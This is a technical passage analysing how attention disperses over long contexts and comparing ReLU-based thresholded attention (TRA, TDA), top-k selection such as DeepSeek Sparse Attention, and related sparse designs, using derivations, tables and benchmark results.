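If the unrelated tokens' weights follow the same distribution at every length, all the sums grow in proportion to $n$. The first term is then $\log n$ plus a constant, and the second is roughly constant. Entropy grows like $\log n$, so normalised entropy tends to 1, as it does with softmax.

Huang and colleagues found that 94% of ReLA's attention weights were exactly zero in a language model with 162 million parameters. If that percentage held at every length, 60 tokens would have nonzero weights in a context of a thousand, and 60,000 would in a context of a million. The table gives the entropy when the nonzero weights are equal. Normally distributed scores make them unequal, but this lowers the entropy by less than half a nat. The last column adds a relevant token with ten times the weight of each of the other tokens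 with nonzero weights.

| Context length | Survivors | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Relevant token's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 4.1 | 0.59 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 600 | 6.4 | 0.69 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 8.7 | 0.76 | 0.17% |
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 11.0 | 0.80 | 0.017% |

A row of attention is sparse if most of its weights are zero, and concentrated if a few tokens hold most of the weight. Every row in the table is 94% sparse, but the longer rows are far from concentrated. A row can also be concentrated without being sparse, as in the earlier entmax example, where two tokens kept 98.5% of the weight although a million others had tiny positive weights.

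A stricter threshold only delays the problem. In the earlier example, a threshold of 4 let through almost no rivals among a thousand but about 32 among a million. A model trained at the shorter length would rarely encounter a rival that passed the threshold. To keep the number of such rivals constant, $p$ must fall like $1/n$, so the threshold must rise with the context length.

*Screening Is Enough* (2026) describes a more recent design that also evaluates each key separately. It scales queries and keys to length 1, so every similarity lies between −1 and 1, and it rejects poor matches completely, using a cutoff that doesn't adjust for context length. The number of chance matches therefore grows with the number of keys in view. In some places, the design limits that number by learning finite windows and excluding all keys outside them.

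### Noise in the output

Each unrelated survivor adds its weighted value vector to the output. Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the relevant token has a weight of 10, and each unrelated survivor has a weight of 1. Vectors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so the noise from $m$ unrelated survivors has a length of about $\sqrt{m}$. That is about 7.7 for 60 survivors, which is less than the relevant token's 10, but about 245 for 60,000.

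Noise grows even faster if the value vectors share a common direction, because their components along that direction don't cancel. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) describes this in linear attention without a normaliser, where contributions along the most common directions build up into a background that hides the relevant item.

Normalising the output or dividing it by $n$ scales the relevant part and the noise equally. If the output in the example is rescaled to length 1, the part from the relevant token has a length of 0.79 at a thousand tokens and 0.04 at a million. ReLA also normalises all the heads in a layer together, so a head that collects a lot of noise reduces the contribution of heads that attend to relevant tokens.

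Removing softmax's normalisation can cause a different failure at new lengths. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) trained single-head models to retrieve the token a fixed distance back, using either softmax or the raw score divided by length. With raw scores, the wider models fitted the token distances that occurred in training but produced wrong scores at greater distances. These models had no ReLU, which would have removed the negative scores but not the large positive ones.

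There is little direct evidence that noise accumulation harms ReLA. Huang and colleagues attribute rectified attention's weakness in long contexts to this accumulation, and add that the strongest chance matches also become stronger as the context grows. But they did not measure the noise in ReLA's output, and ReLA scored higher than softmax on all four of their long-document tasks.

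## Thresholds that rise with context length

With a fixed threshold, the number of unrelated tokens that pass by chance grows in proportion to context length. Huang and colleagues therefore raise the threshold with the query's position, and call this form of ReLU attention Threshold Rectified Attention (TRA). Their Threshold Differential Attention (TDA) computes two sets of TRA weights and subtracts one from the other. Opper (2025) uses the abbreviation TRA for a different method, Threshold Relative Attention, which removes irrelevant keys before softmax and counts distance only over the relevant keys.

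### A threshold computed from position

TRA first scales every query and key to length 1. The score $s_{ij}$ that the query at position $i$ assigns to token $j$ is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The threshold, the weights and the output are

$$\tau_i = \beta\sqrt{\frac{2\log\left((i+1)/\kappa\right)}{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \max(s_{ij} - \tau_i,\, 0)^p, \qquad \text{output} = \text{RMSNorm}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij} v_j\Big)$$

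Here $d$ is the number of components in a query or key, $\beta$ scales the threshold, and $\kappa$ is the average number of chance survivors the design allows per query. The power $p$ controls how strongly the weights favor the highest scores. Huang and colleagues describe $\beta$ as learnable, but they set $\beta = 1$, $\kappa = 1$ and $p = 2$ in their main experiments. The released code, Snap Research's *Threshold Differential Attention (TDA)*, omits $\kappa$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

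The dot product of two independent random unit vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.125 for $d = 64$. The highest of $i$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2 \log i}$ standard deviations above zero, and with $\beta = \kappa = 1$ the threshold follows that value. For $d = 64$, the threshold is 0.46 at a thousand tokens, 0.60 at 100,000 and 0.66 at a million. Raising $\kappa$ to 10 lowers the threshold to that of a context a tenth as long at $\kappa = 1$.

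The formula works only because TRA fixes the lengths of the vectors. Otherwise the model could learn longer queries and keys, which would scale up all the scores and push unrelated tokens over the threshold. The fixed length also limits how high $\beta$ can be. No score exceeds 1, so every row is empty once the threshold reaches 1. With $d = 64$, that happens at about 80 trillion tokens if $\beta = 1$, but at about 3,000 if $\beta = 2$.

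With $p = 2$, a surviving weight is the square of the amount by which the token's score exceeds the threshold, as in entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$, apart from a constant factor. But entmax computes its threshold from the scores, so a strong distractor can raise the threshold and remove the relevant token. In TRA, a distractor does not affect the threshold, so the relevant token stays in the sum, although the distractor's value vector enters with a larger weight.

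### Why few unrelated tokens pass

The proof assumes that the scores of unrelated tokens have mean zero and are sub-Gaussian, which means that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ is the standard deviation of that normal distribution, the chance that an unrelated token scores above $x$ is at most

$$P(s_{ij} > x) \le \exp\left(-\frac{d x^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

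Suppose $\beta = \sigma$. Putting $\tau_i$ in place of $x$ turns the exponent into $-\log((i+1)/\kappa)$, so each unrelated token passes with a probability of at most $\kappa/(i+1)$. The query can attend to at most $i$ of them, and the expected number that pass is therefore at most

$$i \cdot \frac{\kappa}{i+1} < \kappa$$

Expected values add up whether or not the scores are independent, so the bound also holds for repetitive text, where tokens that pass the threshold by chance tend to come in groups.

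Random directions satisfy the assumption with $\sigma = 1$, so $\beta = 1$ is the natural choice. The bound is then quite loose. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, the expected number of chance survivors is about 0.10 at a thousand tokens and 0.07 at a million, so most rows have none.

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\sigma$, the same steps with $\kappa = 1$ give a bound that grows as a power of the context length:

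$$(i+1)^{\,1 - \beta^2/\sigma^2}$$

The theorem in the main text bounds the number of chance survivors by $\kappa$ without stating a condition on $\beta$. The proof needs $\beta \ge \sigma$, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge in the discussion that follows it. The table shows how much this condition matters for normally distributed scores.

| $\beta/\sigma$ | Expected chance survivors, n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Bound at n = 1,000,000 |
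|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 6 | 13 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 820 | 4,300 | 32,000 |

These estimates also assume that unrelated tokens score zero on average. If they averaged 0.1 instead, because queries and keys shared a common direction, a head with $d = 64$ and $\beta = \sigma = 1$ would let about 2 of them past the threshold by chance at a thousand tokens and about 4 at a million. A model could also learn a negative average, which would have the same effect as a higher threshold.

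### From few survivors to low entropy

To prove that TRA does not disperse, Huang and colleagues also assume that at most $r$ relevant tokens pass the threshold at any context length. They divide the weights in each row by their sum before computing entropy, as they do for ReLA.

A row with $S$ survivors has an entropy of at most $\log S$, and writing $\log(1+S)$ instead also covers empty rows. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of $\log(1+S)$ is at most the logarithm of one plus the average of $S$. The average number of survivors is at most $r + \kappa$, so

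$$\mathbb{E}[H] \le \log(1 + r + \kappa), \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[H]}{\log i} \to 0$$

With ten relevant survivors and $\kappa = 1$, the average entropy is at most 2.48 nats at any length. The normalised entropy is therefore at most 0.36 at a thousand tokens and 0.18 at a million.

TRA's result, that normalised entropy tends to zero, is stronger than the one for entmax, which only requires normalised entropy to stay below 1 for some score sequences. But TRA's result depends heavily on the two assumptions. Entmax can disperse when the number of tokens near the top score grows with the context, and the proof for TRA excludes that case by limiting the relevant survivors to $r$. The theorem therefore does not cover a head that has to average over a tenth of a document.

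### When a relevant token drops out

The rising threshold also applies to relevant tokens. A token with score $s$ passes only while

$$\log(i+1) < \frac{d s^2}{2\beta^2} + \log \kappa$$

For $d = 64$ and $\beta = \kappa = 1$, this gives the following limits.

| Score of the relevant token | Context length at which its weight becomes zero |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 3,000 |
| 0.6 | 100,000 |
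| 0.7 | 6.5 million |
| 0.8 | 780 million |

A relevant token with a fixed margin loses weight gradually under softmax, but under TRA it can outscore every unrelated token and still get zero weight. This happens because the threshold is set where the strongest unrelated score is likely to be, and the actual score is sometimes lower. Huang and colleagues trained their models on contexts of 1,024 tokens, where the threshold never exceeds 0.47. In a context of 100,000 tokens, a relevant token would need to score above 0.6, and nothing in such training requires that. The threshold is lower for larger heads. With $d = 128$, a score of 0.5 is enough up to about 9 million tokens.

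As the threshold rises, it reduces a token's weight relative to those of higher-scoring tokens before removing it entirely. If two relevant tokens score 0.8 and 0.7, the first has twice the weight of the second in a context of a thousand tokens and 11 times its weight in a context of a million. This helps if the highest-scoring token is the right one and hurts if it is a distractor.

### Subtracting a second set of weights

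Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Transformer*, introduced differential attention for softmax weights. TDA applies the same subtraction to TRA weights. Each head has two sets of queries and keys, which Huang and colleagues call views, and a single set of values. Both views use the same threshold, and the final weight of token $j$ is

$$\Delta a_{ij} = a^{(1)}_{ij} - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_{ij}$$

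where $\lambda$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a token has weights of 0.04 and 0.03 in the two views, its final weight is 0.025. If it passes the threshold only in the second view, its final weight is −0.015, and the head subtracts that much of its value vector from the output.

Huang and colleagues prove that the two views rarely share a chance survivor. They assume that the scores of an unrelated token are independent across the views. With $\beta = \sigma$, its chance of passing in both is then at most $\kappa^2/(i+1)^2$. Adding this up over the row gives an expected number of shared chance survivors of at most

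$$\frac{\kappa^2}{i+1}$$

With $\kappa = 1$, that is about one row in a thousand at a thousand tokens and one in a million at a million tokens.

However, this theorem doesn't show that subtraction removes chance survivors. Subtraction can reduce an unrelated token's weight only if the token passes the threshold in both views. Under the independence assumption almost none do, so the chance survivors of the first view keep their full weight, and those of the second add negative weights. So the proof that TDA doesn't disperse allows for twice as many survivors as the proof for TRA. Its entropy bound is $\log(1 + 2(r + \kappa))$, which is 3.14 nats for ten relevant survivors per view, compared with 2.48 for TRA.

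Subtraction is more useful when the independence assumption fails. A common word might match nearly every query in both views, and the second view can then cancel some of the word's weight. Huang and colleagues show a head that, for the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", gives "the" a negative weight for many queries and "quick" and "brown" negative weights for only some. Across layers, the largest weight after subtraction is much smaller than the largest weight in either view.

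TDA did not develop an attention sink. As the text grew, the first token's share of attention stayed near or below an even share, while under softmax it rose sharply relative to an even share. Huang and colleagues attribute the lack of a sink to the subtraction. But ReLU attention doesn't need a sink even without a second view, so comparing TDA with softmax can't show that the subtraction made the difference.

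### Checking the assumptions in a trained model

Huang and colleagues ran three diagnostics on a trained TDA model. They present these as a rough check on the assumptions, not a verification. One measures how often scores lie far from zero relative to each layer's standard deviation.

| Layer | Beyond 2 standard deviations | Beyond 3 | Beyond 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
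| 4 | 4.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 7.5% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 11 | 15.7% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.3% | 0.006% |

Scores in layer 0 exceed four standard deviations more than 200 times as often as normally distributed scores would, and even in layer 11 they do so about five times as often. Huang and colleagues judge the tails broadly consistent with the sub-Gaussian assumption. In layer 4, however, scores exceed four standard deviations almost as often as they exceed three.

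Any score with mean zero and a range of −1 to 1 is sub-Gaussian for some $\sigma$, so the shape of the tail matters less than whether $\sigma$ is no larger than $\beta$, as the theorem requires. These measurements can't show whether it is, because they use the raw scores, before the queries and keys are scaled to length 1. They also express each score in units of the layer's own standard deviation, so doubling every score would leave the table unchanged.

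As a rough calculation, suppose the normalised scores had a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the same tail as layer 0. Then $\sigma$ would have to be at least 1.27, and with $\beta = 1$ the bound on chance survivors would grow at least as fast as $n^{0.38}$. At about 3,000 tokens, the threshold is four standard deviations above zero. If half of layer 0's extreme scores were positive, about 21 tokens would pass this threshold, compared with the theorem's bound of one chance survivor on average.

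The true number of chance survivors could be much lower. Query and key vectors vary in length, which makes the tails of the raw scores heavier. Scaling the vectors to length 1 removes this effect. Some high scores presumably also belong to relevant tokens. A direct test would use the normalised scores to count unrelated tokens above the threshold at several context lengths.

#### Relevant survivors and the two views

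The closest measurement to such a test is the average number of relevant survivors per query, which in layer 4 rose from 5.1 in contexts of 256 tokens to 6.9 in contexts of 2,048. Several other active layers behaved similarly. Growth of 36% over an eightfold increase in length is slow, but it doesn't establish the limit that the proof assumes.

Slow growth in the number of survivors would limit dispersion almost as well as a fixed cap. If the number kept growing at the same rate, roughly as $n^{0.15}$, layer 4 would have about 17 survivors at a million tokens, and normalised entropy would still tend to at most 0.15. This projection is uncertain because it extrapolates from 2,048 tokens to contexts hundreds of times longer, where the model might also produce different queries and keys.

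Huang and colleagues computed the correlation between the views' thresholded scores to check whether the views are independent. It averaged 0.12 across the layers of the trained model and 0.08 in an untrained one, so the views don't become copies of each other during training. The average leaves out some layers where one view was almost entirely zero, because the correlation is undefined there.

For rare events, however, even a low correlation can break the bound on shared survivors. Suppose each unrelated token passes in either view with probability $\kappa/n$, and the correlation between passing in one view and passing in the other is $\rho$. The expected number that pass in both is then about

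$$\frac{\kappa^2}{n} + \rho\kappa$$

The first term vanishes as the context grows, but the second doesn't. With $\rho = 0.12$ and $\kappa = 1$, about one row in eight would have a shared chance survivor at any context length. The value 0.12 is the measured correlation, which also includes relevant tokens and the sizes of the weights, so it is not an estimate of $\rho$. Shared survivors aren't necessarily harmful, since they are the ones that subtraction can reduce.

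### Sparsity and heads without survivors

In 162-million-parameter language models, 92% of TRA's weights and 99% of TDA's were exactly zero. ReLA reached 94% without a rising threshold, so the rising threshold did not by itself make attention sparser at the lengths tested. Training can offset a higher threshold by aligning more queries and keys. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the average query can attend to about 512 tokens, so these percentages would correspond to about 41 nonzero weights per query for TRA and 5 for TDA. If $\kappa = 1$ accurately limits how many keys pass the threshold by chance, nearly all of TRA's 41 would have to be relevant.

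Each view in TDA must have learned to admit fewer tokens than TRA does, because subtraction can't explain why TDA has more zeros. A token that passes in either view keeps a nonzero weight after subtraction unless the two terms cancel exactly, so TDA's weights can hardly be sparser than those of either view.

The sparsity formula in the paper's appendix contains an error. Its denominator counts only the tokens a query can attend to, but its numerator counts every zero in the table of weights, including those for later tokens that the causal mask hides. At 1,024 tokens, the formula would give softmax a sparsity of 99.8% and TDA almost 199%. Huang and colleagues report 0% for softmax, so they presumably excluded the masked entries from their calculations.

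Sparsity also varies between layers. On the nine-word sentence about the fox, early and late layers of the TDA model were mostly zeros, but middle layers were only about 50% zeros. This is weak evidence about long contexts, because the threshold for so few tokens is at most about 0.27. The 99% average can't come from inputs like this one, because in a 12-layer model it requires at least 88% zeros in every layer.

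A head can also have no survivors. That is useful when nothing in the context is relevant, but Huang and colleagues warn that too high a threshold can produce dead heads, which contribute nothing. If most heads in a layer are dead, the layer can no longer move information between tokens. The almost empty views they left out of the correlation average suggest some parts of the trained model were already close to this state.

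Dead heads may be hard to revive, because an empty TRA row passes no gradient to its queries, keys or values. Entmax avoids empty rows by always keeping at least one token. If queries and keys pointed in random directions at the start of training, about nine TRA rows in ten would be empty, although early positions have lower thresholds, so weaker matches can pass there. Huang and colleagues suggest that future versions use a separate threshold schedule for each layer or head, especially in the first and last layers.

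### Changing the power and the threshold

To test their choice of power, Huang and colleagues trained TDA models with $\beta = 1$ and four values of $p$. The accuracies are averages over six short multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Power $p$ | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.207 | 39.5% |
| 2 | 3.119 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 3.141 | 40.2% |
| 5 | 3.141 | 39.2% |

A higher power $p$ increases the contrast between tokens above the threshold. At a thousand tokens, a token that scores 0.7 has about 7 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 when $p = 1$, 44 times when $p = 2$, and about 13,000 times when $p = 5$, which leaves the lower-scoring token with almost no influence. Huang and colleagues suggest that $p = 1$ makes attention less expressive and that high powers make the gradients more variable. Squaring also makes the gradient fall smoothly to zero at the threshold, whereas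 with $p = 1$ it jumps.

Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.8 or 0.5 changed average accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. According to the text, validation loss was lowest at 1, but the results table lists 3.114 for 0.8 and 3.119 for 1. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference this small may be due to chance.

The theory predicts a much larger change in the number of chance survivors. For normally distributed scores with $\sigma = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the expected number from 0.1 to about 32 at a thousand tokens. Either those extra survivors do little harm at that length, or the model learns to give unrelated tokens lower scores. The threshold is meant to control noise in longer contexts, where the same change would admit thousands of extra tokens. Benchmarks made of short questions can't measure that benefit.

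### Speed

TRA is easier to compute than entmax because its threshold depends only on the position. A GPU program can calculate the threshold before it computes any scores, so it can process the keys in blocks and add each block's contribution to the output straight away. It doesn't have to search for the threshold or keep the running maximum and total that softmax requires.

In tests with 16-bit arithmetic, Huang and colleagues' program was slower than FlashAttention-2 near 2,000 tokens and up to 1.29 times as fast at 32,000. In a separate test with 32-bit arithmetic and 4,096 tokens, it used tens of megabytes of memory, while simpler implementations needed several gigabytes because they store the full table of attention weights.

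The zeros contribute little to this speed because the published algorithm computes every score and multiplies every block of weights by the corresponding values, even if the whole block is zero. AdaSplash skips such blocks, and a similar step could make TRA faster when the nonzero weights are close together.

The speed tests cover only TRA. TDA runs the same program twice, once for each view, and then subtracts the results. With the same number and size of heads, two runs at 1.29 times the speed of FlashAttention-2 would take about 1.55 times as long as one run of FlashAttention-2. During text generation, TDA also stores two keys and a value for each token in every head, which takes 50% more memory than the usual one key and one value. Both methods still have to compare each new query with every stored key to find which tokens pass the threshold.

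## Keeping a fixed number of tokens

Top-k attention ranks the tokens by score, keeps the $k$ highest and applies softmax to those alone. All other tokens get a weight of exactly zero. The designer sets $k$ in advance, whereas with entmax or TRA the number of tokens kept depends on the scores. Several large language models now use a version of this method, mainly because it reduces the computation needed to process long contexts.

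### What a fixed number guarantees

Only $k$ tokens receive attention, so entropy can't exceed $\log k$ at any context length. *DashAttention* proves that normalised entropy therefore tends to zero as the context grows. With $k = 2{,}048$, entropy is at most 7.6 nats, so normalised entropy is at most 0.65 at 128,000 tokens and 0.55 at a million.

Softmax still dilutes attention within the kept set. If a relevant token scores 5 points above 2,047 rivals with equal scores, it gets about 7% of the weight at temperature 1. That share stays the same as the context grows beyond 2,048 tokens, but if the rivals' scores vary, it keeps falling because the kept rivals tend to have higher scores in a longer context. The table gives the approximate weight of a relevant token that scores 6 when the rivals have standard normal scores.

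| Context length | Softmax over all tokens | Top 2,048 | Top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 11% | 11% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.24% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.8% | 9.5% |

For comparison, entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ gives the same token about three quarters of the weight at a million tokens. A smaller $k$ would help here, but it would hurt when many tokens are relevant. With $k = 64$, top-k attention keeps 63 irrelevant tokens if only one is relevant, and drops 136 relevant tokens if 200 are equally relevant. A threshold of 5.3 would keep all the relevant tokens in both cases, plus an occasional irrelevant one that passes by chance. If nothing in the context is relevant, top-k attention still divides a total weight of one among 64 tokens.

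Unlike entmax weights, top-k weights also jump when the ranking changes. With $k = 2$ and scores of 2, 1 and 0.99, the third token has no weight. Raising its score to 1.01 gives it 27%. If a model ranks tokens by a separate score, small changes in that score don't affect the output between jumps, so the model can't learn how to rank from the ordinary training gradient.

### DeepSeek's sparse attention

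The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) introduced its version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), in an experimental model called DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small network called the lightning indexer first gives each earlier token $s$ a ranking score for the query at position $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\max(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s,\, 0)$$

The indexer has a few heads of its own. Each head $j$ has a query $q_{t,j}$ and a weight $w_{t,j}$, both computed from the querying token $t$, and $k_s$ is the indexer's key for token $s$. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest ranking scores and applies its main softmax attention only to them. All the main attention heads in a layer share this selection, so tokens useful to different heads compete for the same 2,048 places.

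DeepSeek chose the ReLU in this formula for speed. It affects the ranking, but it isn't a threshold on attention, since a token with a ranking score of zero can still be among the top 2,048. It mainly stops a negative dot product in one indexer head from offsetting a positive one in another. If both heads have a weight of 1, a token with dot products of 3 and −2 gets a ranking score of 3, rather than the 1 it would get without the ReLU.

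The indexer can't learn from the model's ordinary training objective, so DeepSeek trained it to match the main attention weights, summed over all heads. DeepSeek kept attention dense and trained only the indexer for the first 2.1 billion tokens, then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion. Because the indexer learns to match the main attention, it also learns to rank a distractor above the relevant token if the main attention tends to do so.

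DeepSeek found that its sparse model was not substantially less accurate on short or long inputs than DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, the dense model it was trained from. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts, the sparse model scored four points higher, though its additional training could account for that gain.

#### A smaller conversion

*GLM-5* (2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a similar conversion with much less additional training, about 20 billion tokens after the indexer's warm-up. At 128,000 tokens, the DSA model scored 6.3 points higher than the dense model on questions from SQuAD and 3.3 points lower on HotpotQA. On two tests of retrieving hidden facts, it matched or slightly outperformed the dense model.

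An experiment with a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, separates the effect of selecting tokens from the effect of retraining. It scores the model on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks.

| Version of GLM-4.7-Flash | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | 93.0 | 79.2 |
| DSA, only the indexer trained | 90.1 | 71.4 |
| DSA, whole model trained on 150 billion tokens | 93.5 | 78.9 |

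Selecting tokens without retraining the model reduced accuracy, especially at the longer length, and retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. Each query loses the tokens outside its selection, and the 7.9-point drop at 128K shows that this can matter. The GLM-5 report nevertheless calls DSA "lossless by construction" because the indexer can reach any earlier token.

The same report tested a fixed limit based on position in a different, 9-billion-parameter model. In half of its layers, each query could attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. Even after training on 190 billion tokens, the model scored 44.9 on RULER at 128K, compared with 75.3 for full attention. Unlike top-k attention, this window excludes distant tokens whether or not they are relevant.

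#### Compressed tokens in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models for contexts of a million tokens. In some layers, the models compress the stored keys and values into one entry for every four tokens, and an indexer with the same ReLU formula ranks these entries. The smaller model, Flash, keeps 512 entries, and the larger one, Pro, keeps 1,024. Each query can also attend to the latest 128 tokens in uncompressed form.

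These layers alternate with others that compress every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries. A million tokens produce about 7,800 entries, and the number grows with the context, so DeepSeek-V4 limits the number of competitors only in some of its layers. By the softmax margin formula, dividing the number of competitors by 128 lowers the required margin by 4.9 points. Every head also has a learned constant in its softmax denominator, which serves as an attention sink.

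On MRCR, a retrieval test, accuracy was stable up to 128K tokens and visibly worse beyond that. At a million tokens, Pro scored 83.5, between Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. These models differ in much more than their attention, and DeepSeek gives no results for a dense version of V4, so we can't tell from these scores whether selection helped or hurt. The reductions in computation and memory are clearer. At a million tokens, Pro uses 27% as much computation per generated token and 10% as much key-value memory as DeepSeek-V3.2.

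A later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), again focuses on compressing that memory. The design has a hierarchical indexer and reuses token selections across layers. If a shared selection leaves out a relevant token, every layer that uses that selection misses it.

### Fifty-fold sparsity without retraining

*Inference Time Context Sparsity* (Joshi, Dixit et al., 2026) tested how much of the context existing models can ignore without retraining. It applied top-k attention to 20 models from five families. At 50-fold sparsity, each head attends to 2% of the tokens, or about 650 in a context of 32K.

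The 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B stayed within 2 points of its dense accuracy on four kinds of task:

- retrieval and question answering on a hard subset of RULER, with 32K tokens
- retrieval and question answering on LOFT, with 128K tokens
- competition mathematics from AIME 2025, with answers of about 25,000 tokens
- software repairs from the Django part of SWE-bench, in sessions of about 67 turns on average

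The software result is less certain than the others. Of 114 tasks, only 58 produced a valid result in all three conditions (dense, 5-fold and 50-fold sparsity), partly because the server often crashed in the sparse runs. The dense model solved 45 of these 58 tasks and the 50-fold sparse model solved 44. When Joshi and colleagues also counted runs that used up their allowed turns, the dense model scored 50 out of 70 and the 50-fold sparse model scored 47. The sparse runs got stuck repeating commands slightly more often.

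Smaller models with standard attention did worse. On the RULER subset, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 60 to 38 at 50-fold sparsity, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed within 3 points of its dense score. Choosing tokens by random sampling instead of strictly by rank brought the small models close to their dense accuracy, which suggests that they rely on information spread over many low-scoring tokens. Joshi and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5 models tolerate sparsity better because they combine softmax attention with linear attention layers, which can still carry information from the whole context.

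Two features of the method also make sparsity easier to tolerate than in a deployed system. The method selected tokens by their exact attention scores, which requires computing every score. It also applied sparsity only during generation. The model read the prompt with dense attention, so its stored keys and values already contained information from the full context. That may be why, on the RULER subset, Qwen3.5-27B came close to its dense accuracy with only four selected tokens per head plus 64 attention-sink tokens.

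Joshi and colleagues also argue that dense attention is unsuited to long contexts in principle. If value vectors have $d$ components and there are more than $d + 1$ tokens, two different sets of weights can produce the same output, so the output loses some information about the weights. But this also applies to top-k attention when $k$ exceeds $d + 1$, as when it keeps 650 tokens and the head has 128 components, a typical size.

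### Lower cost or better focus

DSA's developers mainly wanted to reduce computation. Its main attention compares each query with 2,048 tokens instead of the whole context, although a less compute-intensive indexer still has to examine every token. In Joshi and colleagues' tests at 128K tokens, attention at 50-fold sparsity ran up to 10.5 times as fast as a dense program when the selected tokens were already known. With the same arrangement of heads, it ran at most 2.5 times as fast when a working selection method had to choose the tokens.

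Equal accuracy is a success for that aim because it shows that the discarded tokens contributed little, but it doesn't show that selection prevented dispersion. If many weak tokens had been taking attention from the relevant ones, removing them should have raised accuracy above the dense level. The large models may already have learned margins wide enough for these lengths. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, any harm from dispersion could also have occurred while the model read the prompt, before selection began.

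Keeping a constant percentage of tokens also gives a weaker guarantee than keeping a constant number. At 50-fold sparsity, the number of kept tokens grows in proportion to the context, as it does in ReLA, so attention can still disperse. If each question needed only a fixed number of tokens, models should tolerate greater sparsity in longer contexts, but Joshi and colleagues found no increase in tolerance between 32K and 128K tokens on LOFT.

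### Selection beyond the training length

Tests on contexts longer than those in training are more informative about dispersion, provided they control for unfamiliar positions. *Depth-Staggered Fibonacci Spacing for Sparse Attention* (2026) shows why that control matters, using models trained on 1,024 tokens and tested on 4,096. The dense model was better at the training length, but its perplexity tripled from 33 to 100 at the longer one, while models that attended only to tokens at certain fixed distances stayed almost level. The paper attributes their stability to RoPE, because nearly all of those distances had occurred in training.

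Hu and colleagues controlled for this by giving several designs the same position encoding, HoPE, which keeps only RoPE's fast rotations. They trained all the models on 8K tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models had to find one fact in a long text.

| Attention | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 99 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Full, with log scaling | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | not tested |
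| NSA (fixed number of blocks) | 89 | 61 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| DashAttention (variable number, chosen by entmax) | 85 | 71 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| HiLS (fixed number of blocks) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Limiting the number of blocks was not enough, since NSA did worse than full attention at 16K and 32K. NSA's eight highest-ranked blocks included the fact, in at least one place in the network, in 84% of cases at 8K but only 34% at 64K. Full attention improved greatly when Hu and colleagues multiplied its scores by a factor that reached only 1.28 at 128K, so dispersion probably caused much of its failure. HiLS selection still did better on a harder task with several similar facts, scoring 88% at 128K, compared with 48% for full attention with scaling.

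HiLS's accuracy also depended on its position encoding. With RoPE, its accuracy on the single-fact task fell from 100% at 8K to zero at 16K. Without any position encoding, HiLS scored only 16% on the task with several facts at 32K, even though the required facts were in the eight highest-ranked blocks in 97.5% of cases. They were in the top-ranked block in only 39%. HiLS weights its selected blocks by their ranking scores, so a required block can be selected and still get too little weight.

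DSA's selection method has had mixed results in longer contexts. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) compared it with dense attention on RULER, using DCA, a position method that keeps all distances within the trained range. At a million tokens, dense attention scored 40.0 and DSA scored 36.8, while the paper's own recursive form of sparse attention scored 60.5. Dense attention with YaRN instead of DCA scored 1.6, so the position method mattered far more than whether the model used DSA. But at 131K tokens, DSA with YaRN did better than dense attention with either position method.

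The number of blocks kept can matter too. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* (2025) trained models on contexts of 4K tokens, and they still worked on contexts of up to 32 million. At that length, a model trained to select 8 blocks did much better than one trained to select 64. The paper attributes this to the small selection forcing the model to learn to rank blocks more discriminatingly. But keeping fewer blocks also dilutes the relevant block less, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

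## How thresholded attention compares with softmax in tests

Small models with thresholded attention can work on inputs a thousand times longer than those they were trained on, a length at which softmax models fail almost completely. The threshold is only part of the reason, because these models also need a suitable positional encoding and a way to rescale their scores as the context grows. In language models with a few hundred million parameters, thresholds make little difference on inputs within the training length, and their advantage on longer inputs varies widely from test to test.

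### Recalling, copying, reversing and sorting

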